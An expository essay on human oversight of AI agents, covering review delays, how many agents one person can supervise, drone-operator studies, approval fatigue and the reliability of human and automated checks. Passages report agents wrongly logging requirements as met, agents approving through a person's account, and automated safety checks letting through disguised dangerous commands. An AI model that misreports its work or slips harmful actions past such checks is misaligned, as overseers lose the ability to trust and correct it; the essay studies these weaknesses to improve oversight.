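Work waits longer when it needs a colleague's approval. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that Google expected feedback on a code change within 24 working hours, and that reviews at Meta started to feel slow after about 24 hours. Contributors to Linux could wait more than a week at busy times. These figures predate the spread of coding agents, but reviews in large projects can still be slow. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports how long changes took to go from proposal to merge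 in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models. In the most recent period it studied, the median was 1.04 days in vLLM and 0.62 days in SGLang, but the slowest tenth took more than two weeks in both. If each of the shop's 40 subgoals waited a day for review, the project would take about 41 days, and an AI that worked instantly would save only 20 hours.

Some short waits may mean that nobody looked closely. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied changes that coding agents proposed to public software projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Of the accepted changes, 57.7% were accepted within six minutes. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. However, a developer may have checked a change before it was proposed, which the public record would not show.

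Russo also found that differences between projects explained about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' proposals took to resolve, after accounting for factors such as the size of the change and which agent wrote it. Waiting time seems to depend partly on how an organisation handles decisions, so a company may be able to shorten it without changing the planner or the AI.

### Delay in different kinds of work

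Whether human delay matters depends on what else takes time. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people watched an agent carry out tasks on websites and stepped in when necessary. On standard tasks, the agent worked for 93 seconds on average and the person for 24. The agent hardly waited because its user was already there, but the user had to watch it for the whole task. Participants were neutral on whether the agent had saved them time.

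The table compares these tasks with other kinds of work. The last two columns show how many times as fast each would become if the AI and its software tools, or the person, took no time. The rows marked "example" use made-up durations.

| Work | Person | AI and tools | Physical process | Instant AI | Instant person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched web task | 24 seconds | 93 seconds | none | 4.9 | 1.3 |
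| The shop's subgoals (example) | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | none | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Coding session, gaps capped at an hour | 1.2 hours | 40 minutes | none | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Code change with a day's review (example) | 24 hours | 30 minutes | none | 1.02 | 49 |
| Overnight laboratory culture (example) | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 16 hours | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Waiting for human decisions can take up most of a software project's time, because computers run most of the tests and there are no slow physical processes to wait for. The same is true of mathematics when a computer can check the proof. In a laboratory, a faster planner usually makes little difference, because bacteria take just as long to grow and the person can choose the next subgoal in the meantime. Construction has similar pauses, such as when a concrete floor has to harden before builders can put weight on it. Human delay can still matter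 in such work. If a culture is ready at two in the morning and the researcher arrives at nine, the project loses seven hours.

Faster AI can move work from the bottom of this table towards the middle. OpenAI says its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results in the morning, and it expects its faster service to allow several rounds during a working day. A 15-minute decision hardly matters when there is one round a night, but it takes up a quarter of the time when there is a round every hour.

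In many business settings, a delay of a few minutes is acceptable. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 66% of the deployed agents in its survey could take minutes or longer to respond. Only five of the 20 cases it studied through interviews needed an immediate response. The survey asked about the agents' own response times, so it doesn't show that users would accept an extra hour while an agent waits for approval.

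In financial trading and network defence, the deadline may pass before anyone can decide. People take about a quarter of a second to react to even a simple signal, and an automated trading system can place many orders in that time. If an intruder needs four minutes to copy the shop's customer records, a developer who takes 15 minutes to respond will approve a countermeasure too late. OpenAI describes engineers using its fast service during outages to read logs and prepare a fix, while they remain responsible for judgement and deployment. That works for an outage that lasts an hour, but an attack that takes seconds is too fast for an engineer to judge the fix. A person can still plan the response, but only beforehand, for example by telling the system to block any account that downloads more than a thousand customer records in a minute.

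### Shortening the wait

The developer can queue several subgoals so that the AI starts the next one immediately. If the developer sends the shop's 40 subgoals in batches of four, finished work waits for review ten times instead of forty. With the same attention time per subgoal, the project takes 25 hours instead of 30, or 7 instead of 12 with the faster AI. But the developer checks each result only after the AI has built on it, and so finds problems like the split accounts later.

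A person can also settle some decisions in advance with a standing rule, such as "continue if all the tests pass". *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) models this for regulated financial firms. In the model, which its authors did not test on real cases, the average time per case is

automated time + (share of cases sent to a person) × (time until the person has reviewed them)

If a rule settles 70% of the shop's decisions, only 12 of the 40 need 15 minutes of the developer's time. The project then takes 23 hours, or 5 with the faster AI. This saves more than queueing because the developer no longer looks at the other 28 results. But the rule will make mistakes that its author did not foresee. For example, it would have accepted the first database query because the query passed all its tests.

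*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three levels of human involvement. Approving every decision gives the strongest control but is slow, and people tend to approve without thinking when there are too many decisions. Watching for exceptions is faster but relies on vigilance, which fades. Setting objectives and reviewing overall results can cover the most work, but the person learns of harm to individuals late. The book proposes combining the three according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. For the shop, that could mean a standing rule for changes to the download button and the developer's approval for anything that merges customer accounts.

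Handing the approval to another AI almost removes the wait. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that the first AI review typically arrived one to five minutes after someone proposed a change. But if that review replaces the person's decision, no human has judged the result. It can also become unclear who made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) found this problem at a startup that let agents submit approvals through a person's account.

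The AI can also keep working while it waits for an answer. Suppose it asks the developer whether customers should get one spreadsheet per year or a single file. It could build the download button, since the feature needs one either way. Or it could guess the answer and start on that version. If the developer takes 15 minutes to reply and the guess is right 80% of the time, guessing saves 12 minutes per question on average. A wrong guess loses no time compared with waiting, as long as the AI can discard the work completely and start again.

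That condition may be hard to meet. In the experiments by Gulati and colleagues, an answer that came halfway through a task hardly helped, so an AI that has guessed wrong may have trouble recovering. Some actions, such as emailing every customer a link to the new file, can't be undone. Even when the guess can be reversed, the developer may accept the finished spreadsheet without considering the alternative, leaving the AI to make the choice.

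## How many AI workers one person can direct

While an AI spends 30 minutes on the database query, the developer at the online shop can give other AIs work on other parts of the site. Each project still has to wait for the developer's decisions, but the shop gets more done in a day. The number of AIs the developer can direct now depends on how much attention each one needs.

Research on controlling several robots supplies a formula for this limit. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), defined neglect time as how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time the person then spends getting it going again. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep busy, is

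(neglect time / interaction effort) + 1

A developer can ignore an AI worker for its machine time (m) and then spends attention time (h) on it, so the number of workers one developer can direct, called fan-out, is m/h + 1. If each subgoal takes 30 minutes of machine time and 5 minutes of attention, fan-out is seven. While one worker runs, the developer attends to the other six for five minutes each. Together the seven complete 12 subgoals an hour, compared with 1.7 for a single worker that never has to wait for the developer.

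If the AI becomes ten times as fast at the same subgoals, fan-out drops to 1.6. Maximum output stays at 12 subgoals an hour, because each still takes five minutes of the developer's time. A developer with one worker would go from completing 1.7 subgoals an hour to 7.5. A developer who already directs seven workers would get each project back sooner and could manage with two workers, but would complete no more subgoals.

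A high fan-out does not necessarily mean high output. Olsen and Goodrich noted that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the point where it needs help. They also described a robot that takes instructions in formal logic and then runs alone for a long time, but instructing it takes so long that it needs more attention overall. A developer who writes a ten-page specification to keep a coding agent busy all afternoon may have the same problem. Extra robots also don't help when a task has no room for them. A task with two targets needs at most two robots, and robots that start in the same corner get in each other's way, much as coding agents do when they edit the same file.

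Neglect time is also different from METR's time horizon. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against reading that horizon as the time a person can safely leave an agent unattended. Using a five-hour horizon as neglect time in the formula, with five minutes of attention, would give a meaningless 61 workers per person.

### Queues for the developer's attention

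The formula assumes that workers never need the person at the same moment. In practice, some subgoals take ten minutes and others an hour, so results sometimes arrive together and have to queue. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) notes that the formula also assumes a perfectly efficient operator, who is never idle while a vehicle needs help and always turns to the right one.

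Suppose that requests arrive at random and that the attention each one needs also varies randomly around its average, h. The average wait is then

w = h × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of time the person is busy. With h at five minutes, workers wait 5 minutes on average when the person is busy half the time, 20 minutes at 80% and 95 minutes at 95%. Going from 80% to 95% gets 19% more done and makes every worker wait almost five times as long.

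These figures overstate the waits for a small team, because a worker that is already waiting can't make another request. Queueing theory has a standard model for this case, in which one repairer looks after a fixed number of machines. With the shop's averages of 30 and 5 minutes, and the same random variation, the model gives the following results.

| Workers | Developer busy | Average wait | Subgoals per hour |
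|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 2 minutes | 4.9 |
| 5 | 64% | 4 minutes | 7.7 |
| 7 | 81% | 8 minutes | 9.8 |
| 10 | 96% | 17 minutes | 11.5 |
| 14 | almost 100% | 35 minutes | 12.0 |

If nothing varied, seven workers would fill the developer's time exactly and produce 12 subgoals an hour. With variation, they produce 9.8. Adding seven more workers would raise the rate to 12, but each result would then wait more than half an hour for the developer.

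### Experiments with drone operators

Military researchers have tested how many vehicles a person can handle, because armed forces would like one operator to control several drones. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the fan-out formula:

neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In one study, 12 people, most of them officers or trainee officers, each supervised four simulated drones on missions against air defences. The drones flew themselves along routes planned in advance. The operators replanned when circumstances changed and, in three of the four versions of the software, ordered each drone to arm and fire.

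A drone that needed help waited an average of 35 seconds when it was queueing behind another drone, 81.5 seconds while the operator decided what to do and gave the command, and 263.7 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was smallest with a version that armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

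Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed attention. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is weak, but dashboards for AI workers could easily cause the same distraction.

Some of this waiting should be easier to avoid with AI workers. A coding agent can send an alert when it finishes, whereas these operators had to spot that a drone was circling for no reason. The revised formula is also too pessimistic for software, since it counts a minute of waiting as a minute of the operator's time. That is a reasonable precaution when a neglected drone may fly into enemy fire, but a coding agent just stops, and the developer can do other work in the meantime.

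*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni et al., 2007) compares nine experiments in which one person controlled between 1 and 12 vehicles. People controlled more vehicles mainly by making fewer decisions about each one. When operators had to approve the computer's proposals for both the route and the mission, they could handle about four or five vehicles. In the experiments that reached 8 to 12, the computer steered the vehicles without needing approval, or the operator could only veto its decisions.

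One of the experiments also estimated the cost of fuel, missed targets and delays. By that estimate, the best number was two to four drones per person, and performance was predicted to be significantly worse beyond about five. These comparisons are rough because the reviewers graded each system's level of automation afterwards and because most studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable.

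Relying on a human veto also has dangers. During the Iraq war, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had about 15 seconds to overrule the computer, with confusing displays and too little training. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

How busy the operator is may be a better guide than the number of vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. If the same threshold applies to the developer, the table above suggests directing five workers, not seven.

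### Switching between tasks

A developer who turns from the worker on the order query to the one fixing a bug in the payment page has to remember what the second worker was doing and why. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation. They couldn't measure it, because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when the operator understood its situation again.

If the developer needs three minutes to reorient after each switch, each subgoal takes eight minutes of their time instead of five. Fan-out then falls from 7 to just under 5, and maximum output falls from 12 subgoals an hour to 7.5. With the faster AI, which finishes in three minutes, the developer could also reach 7.5 by staying with one worker. In general, directing several workers gets more done only if switching takes less time than waiting for the AI. As AI gets faster, a developer who keeps subgoals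 the same size therefore has less reason to run many workers at once.

Switching between similar tasks should be easier. Nehme and Cummings describe operators who group vehicles by region or type of task to simplify the job, and note that switching can be harder between some pairs of tasks than others. In their simulation, the effect of mixing vehicle types depended heavily on how busy it kept the operator, and mixed teams that needed less attention could do better than uniform ones.

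When a software developer directs several agents in the same part of the code, the tasks are easier to keep in mind together, but the agents are more likely to make conflicting changes. Assigning the agents to unrelated projects avoids these conflicts but requires the developer to remember more.

### Developers with several coding agents

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran coding agents in parallel. Eight of them usually ran three at once, and most ran between two and four. The most each person had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, not counting the 20 cloud agents to which one developer sent small, isolated problems. On average they did 45% of their coding with several agents at once, and three people did at least 80% that way.

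The developers started running several agents at once to fill the time they spent waiting for one, and some found that their free time disappeared. One developer with five or six agents was almost always answering their questions or redirecting them, and compared it to "doing full-time coding again". Another expected that working on several features at once would get the brain "fried quickly", and a third couldn't remember what instructions they had given an agent in another window. All 14 developers said that coordinating and monitoring the agents added work.

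The developers also missed requests, as the drone operators had. They would return to a session and find it stuck on an unanswered question. They most consistently missed questions and errors, which needed the fastest response.

Most of the 14 split the work so that their agents would not work on the same code. One had found that reconciling overlapping work in one project took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have. Two kept their agents in separate projects, and another accepted the overlap and resolved the conflicts later.

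These interviews probably make parallel work look better than it is, because Long and colleagues recruited people who already did it often, which left out anyone who had tried it and given up. The interviews also don't measure how fatigue builds up over a day or a month.

Long and colleagues then tested a tool that maps which tasks depend on each other, keeps a log for each agent and flags agents that need an answer. Sixteen developers, nearly all fairly new to parallel work, had 20 minutes to complete six small programming jobs with the tool and 20 minutes for six comparable jobs without it.

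| Average per developer | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Jobs completed, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Jobs completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising | 2.6 | 4.0 |

Jobs completed per minute rose by 63%, so good support can substantially increase how much work one person directs. But the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The experiment also left out much of the work that limits fan-out. Nobody had to review the code or merge it into a shared project, and at a rate of one job every two and a quarter minutes, they would have had little time to do either.

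Reading all the code would be difficult even with one agent. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code per minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. A minute's output could therefore take up to ten minutes to read. One of the interviewed developers read the agents' written notes instead of the code. This takes less time per agent, so the developer can direct more of them, but has to trust each agent's account of its own work.

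### Ten thousand agents

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 autonomous agents found it under the direction of the company's mathematicians. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026), the agents took 88 hours.

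If all the agents ran the whole time, they worked for 880,000 agent-hours. If each agent-hour had required a one-minute human decision, those decisions would have taken 880,000 minutes, enough to keep about 167 people busy for all 88 hours. With eight-hour shifts, OpenAI would have needed 500 people. At the shop's rate of one person for every seven workers, it would have needed about 1,430 people on duty at any moment.

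These figures are only an illustration, because not every agent needs its own human planner. Doing without one is also easier in mathematics. OpenAI published the proof in a form that a computer can check (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026), so nobody had to approve each agent's steps to trust the result.

### Layers of managers

The chief executive of a large company directs thousands of employees through layers of managers, without speaking to each one, and perhaps people could direct AI workers the same way. If every manager can direct seven others, whether people or AIs, then ten thousand AI workers would need 1,429 people directly above them, then layers of 205, 30 and 5, and one person at the top. The upper layers add only 241 people, about 17% more. But the hierarchy doesn't reduce the number of people needed to choose and check the workers' subgoals, which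 is still 1,429.

Each layer also adds delay. If a question waits 10 minutes for each person and then takes 5 minutes to handle, it needs 75 minutes to get through all five layers, before any answer comes back down. Information also gets lost along the way, as Hayek warned about reports to a central planner. If every handoff preserved 90% of what mattered, only 59% would reach the top.

Companies reduce these costs by letting junior managers make most decisions, and a company that directs AI workers could do the same. People would still choose all the subgoals, but the choices would be split among many people, whose plans would have to fit together.

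A person can also direct a group with a single decision. If the shop needs the same change on ten pages, the developer can specify it once and give each page to a different worker. The attention each subgoal takes is then

(time to choose and specify / number of workers) + time to check one result

Suppose the developer spends five minutes on each subgoal, with four going to choosing and specifying it and one to checking the result. If ten workers share one instruction, the developer spends only 1.4 minutes per subgoal, and maximum output rises from 12 subgoals an hour to about 43. If checking takes four minutes and choosing and specifying take one, output rises to just under 15. Sharing instructions is therefore most useful for repetitive work whose results are quick to check.

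The workers in a group can also coordinate among themselves. In one experiment that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, simulated munitions searched for targets and decided among themselves which would attack, while the operator set only high-level goals. Even then, the researchers estimated that one person could control only eight. A company could go further and put AI managers between the person and the workers, but the AI managers would then choose most of the subgoals. Zhu and Cai also warn that organizing agents into teams can lead to correlated failures, so an AI manager might overlook a mistake its workers made.

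## Human errors in checking finished steps

A planner has to judge the last result before choosing the next subgoal. If the developer at the online shop accepts a database query that leaves out half of a customer's orders, the AI will build the spreadsheet file and the download button on that query, and each later step will make the mistake harder to fix.

If each review catches a fraction d of the errors, the chance that an error survives k reviews is

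(1 − d)ᵏ

With d at 50%, one error in eight survives three reviews. The formula holds only if each review is an independent chance to notice the error, which isn't true when the same person looks again. Suppose the developer catches 90% of ordinary coding mistakes but only 10% of mistakes about how customers behave, and the two kinds are equally common. A single review still catches half of all errors, but 36.5% survive three reviews instead of 12.5%, and nearly all of those are mistakes about customers. After ten reviews, 17% of all errors still remain. A colleague who answers customers' emails would probably find more of the mistakes about customers than the developer would on a fourth reading.

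Review quality matters more in a long project. If the AI gets 10% of the shop's 40 subgoals wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, the finished feature has two errors on average and a 13% chance of having none. If reviewers catch 90%, that chance rises to 67%.

Errors can also go unnoticed for a long time even when evidence against them is available. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents working without people. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. Restarting from just before the error would have been enough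 in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the fault was in the plan or the instructions and would have recurred.

These logs cover only failures, so they can't show how often an early error turns out to be harmless. The annotations are also rough. Claude placed the error within one step of the mistake that human labellers considered decisive in 59% of the runs they had also labelled. Still, the pattern is a reason to check early steps especially carefully, and to ask what else in the plan depended on a mistake before telling the AI to fix it.

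### What people notice in an agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, the agent built around joint planning. It browses the web and shows its user a log of its steps with screenshots.

In the first study, participants had the agent order a pizza, list the tuna appetizers on a recipe site and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They ran all three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Among the attempts that finished, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were wrong. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached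 the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

Participants found the log long and repetitive, so the researchers tried shorter displays. In the second study, people returned to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct, using a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to screenshots, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The third study, a controlled test with 12 new people, compared the standard log with a version that added the checklist and linked each item to the evidence. Each person judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The percentages for this test are calculated from its published averages.

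| Study | Display | Wrong answers spotted | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of summaries | Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Comparison of summaries | Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Comparison of summaries | Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |
| Controlled test | Standard log | 54% | 92% | 3.9 minutes |
| Controlled test | Log with checklist | 54% | 100% | 3.7 minutes |

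The checklist looked best in the comparison of summaries, but each display was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of its lead. In the controlled test, people spotted 13 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the new display or the standard log. Overall accuracy was higher with the new display (77%, versus 73% with the log) only because its users rejected no right answers, while users of the log rejected two.

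The new display saved time. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the standard log. But it also made people who accepted a wrong answer more confident in it, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the standard log. The study had too few participants to rule out a real gain in accuracy, but a company that judged the display by its users' confidence would overrate it.

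People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart probably encouraged this, because it showed a sensible sequence of steps without showing whether the agent had carried them out properly. The checklist showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly logged a requirement as met.

Errors are much easier to catch when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes faulty in ways that failed its checks, and sometimes faulty but able to pass them. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects, despite feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the fault or misread evidence of it. The shop's first query had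 this kind of defect and passed the tests for all three customers.

Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks, and these studies partly share that limitation. A planner who chose the subgoal knows more about what the result should look like than someone judging an unfamiliar answer. But participants in the controlled test knew that their job was to find errors, and several said they would make less effort in everyday life.

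### Approval fatigue and anchoring

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. After many requests, people stop reading them closely, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97% in August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, so they can be more critical of a plan than of a single command when the decision seems worth their attention.

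Anthropic also tested whether people refuse dangerous requests. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may be a selection effect, since people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make an automated alternative the default. Developers protecting their own work might do better, but they would have to refuse more than three times as often to catch half of such commands.

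Other evidence also suggests that users often approve actions without careful thought. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request lacked information they needed. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

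Even an alert person can judge badly because of anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A developer who opens a neat table of orders may assume it is complete and look only for errors in the orders listed.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) combines these effects in its claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly approve an agent's work lose the attention and skill they need to catch its mistakes. If a company then trains the AI on these poor approvals, it rewards whatever a tired reviewer accepts, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. This would be a particular problem for MONA, which relies on the overseer's approval.

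Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and that following a long plan while it is carried out is much harder than judging a page. This difference is a good reason to expect people to adapt slowly, but it does not show that they will fail to adapt. In the permission test, people's attention fell within a session, but the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker.

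Several of their remedies suit a human planner. To reduce anchoring, reviewers can write down what they expect before they look at the result. The developer could estimate how many orders a regular customer should have, then compare the estimate with the query's output. Companies can also rotate reviewers, require breaks and group related changes into one review, though people can miss more in a larger review.

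Another remedy is to plant known errors in the AI's output. If the developer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, d is about 60% for errors of that kind. Few companies know this number for their own reviewers, and without it they can't tell whether a review protects them or only adds delay. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to evaluate employees.

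### The price of reliability

A company can save attention by having people check only the results most likely to be wrong, but how much it saves depends on whether the AI can identify those results. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, measured this in *READY or Not*.

They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. A rule accepted verdicts above a chosen level of confidence and sent the rest to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

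(share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts) + (share reviewed × reviewer's success rate)

Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to choose each system's confidence level, then tested that level on the other half. To pass, a cautious estimate of reliability had to reach 76%.

Without review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. Meeting the target required a person to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. That is 96 more reviews per thousand cases for GPT-5.4, or eight hours of work at five minutes per review.

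The difference came from how well each system's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong verdict, confidence was higher in the right one about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, compared with 50% by chance. The verdicts that skipped review were therefore right about 84% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4.

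However, nobody reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, and the amount of review needed depends heavily on that assumption.

| Assumed success of reviewers | Cases to review, GPT-5.4 | Cases to review, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

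If reviewers made no mistakes, the two systems would need almost the same amount of review. A system that can flag verdicts that may be wrong is most useful to a company whose reviewers are fallible. If reviewers get 90% of cases right, and the AI is less accurate than that even on its highest-confidence verdicts, no amount of review can raise overall accuracy above 90%.

The exact size of the gap between the two systems deserves less weight than its direction. Some systems produce only a few levels of confidence, so a company can't set precisely how many cases to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because the nearest confidence level available for Qwen far overshot the target.

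### Automatic checks

Machines should do most of the checking when a computer can verify the result mechanically, as a proof checker can with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement being checked matches the question mathematicians asked.

Software tests work in a similar way, but they usually cover only examples that somebody thought of. A developer could add a test for customers with two email addresses, and it would catch that error every time. Until the developer thinks of such customers, rerunning the existing tests won't catch it.

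AI reviewers can look for problems that nobody listed in advance. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and that rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. An earlier version did somewhat worse on 52 dangerous actions from real use, missing 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

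Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, accepted that the automated check is better than constant requests for approval but noted that it let through 11% of the commands. He also asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks. In such an attack, for example, a malicious software package could describe a harmful command as an ordinary step in running its tests.

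Adding a human to the automated check would have helped very little in this experiment. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so their refusals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. They refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Testers and the automated check therefore tended to miss the same commands, and multiplying their separate miss rates would make the combination look safer than it was.

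People and AI agents can complement each other better as checkers when they examine different things. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs. The person caught only 12%, 12% and 26% of the worker agents' errors, but these often took scientific judgement to recognize, such as a plot of the results that didn't make physical sense.

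Software can take over checks such as whether the query runs, whether the totals add up and whether a change breaks something else, which would also shorten the queues for human review that can hold back a company's output. Software can't determine what the result is for, partly because people often work that out only when they see it. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant decided that five of the six tuna recipes were "probably good enough". The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation. Other participants changed their pizza order after seeing the menu.

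At the shop, an automatic test can confirm that the AI joined two accounts correctly, but it can't show whether a customer who uses separate addresses for work and home wants both sets of orders in the same file.

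## How large each subgoal should be

The developer at the online shop could approve each action the AI takes, such as running one query. A larger subgoal might be the query with its tests, and a still larger one the whole download feature, including the query, the file and the download button, with no checks until it is ready. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes the extreme case, where software works through a backlog of tasks continuously and people step in only when something fails.

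As subgoals grow, the person makes fewer decisions and the AI has to make the ones in between. A developer who asks only for the query decides what comes next, while one who asks for the whole feature leaves the AI to choose the order of the steps and decide whether to fix the split accounts first. Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy describe a related change in the person's role, from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. However, a person can become a mere approver even while the subgoals stay tiny.

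### Balancing reviews against rework

Smaller subgoals reduce the time lost to rework but increase the time spent on reviews. A simple model shows how to balance the two. Suppose the AI makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate λ per hour of its own work, so the probability that it completes a subgoal of L hours without one is e^(−λL). Suppose also that each review takes c hours, including the wait for the person and the time they spend reviewing. The reviewer is assumed to notice every failure, and the AI then redoes the subgoal from the start.

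Each attempt takes L + c hours, and the AI needs e^(λL) attempts on average. An hour of useful work therefore takes

(1 + c/L) × e^(λL)

hours. The first factor shrinks as subgoals grow and the second increases. Their product is lowest when

L = (−c + √(c² + 4c/λ)) / 2

If a worker succeeds half the time on 8 hours of its own work (λ of about 0.087 per hour) and each review takes 10 minutes, the best subgoal takes the AI about 1.3 hours, and reviews and rework add 26% to the project's time. The exact size matters little near this point, since subgoals of 45 minutes to two hours keep the overhead at about 30% or less. The overhead rises to 70% with 15-minute subgoals and 104% with 8-hour subgoals.

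| Case | Best subgoal, in the AI's own time | Right first time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-minute review | 1.3 hours | 89% | 26% |
| 1.4-minute review | 30 minutes | 96% | 9% |
| 24-hour review | 8.5 hours | 48% | 699% |
| 10-minute review, AI ten times as reliable | 4.3 hours | 96% | 8% |
| 10-minute review, AI ten times as fast | 22 minutes | 73% | 100% |

The last row assumes that the faster AI makes as many errors per task as the slower one, so it has an even chance of failing within 48 minutes instead of 8 hours. It needs a review every 22 minutes, and half the project's time goes to reviews and rework. Although the AI works ten times as fast, the project finishes only about 6.3 times as fast.

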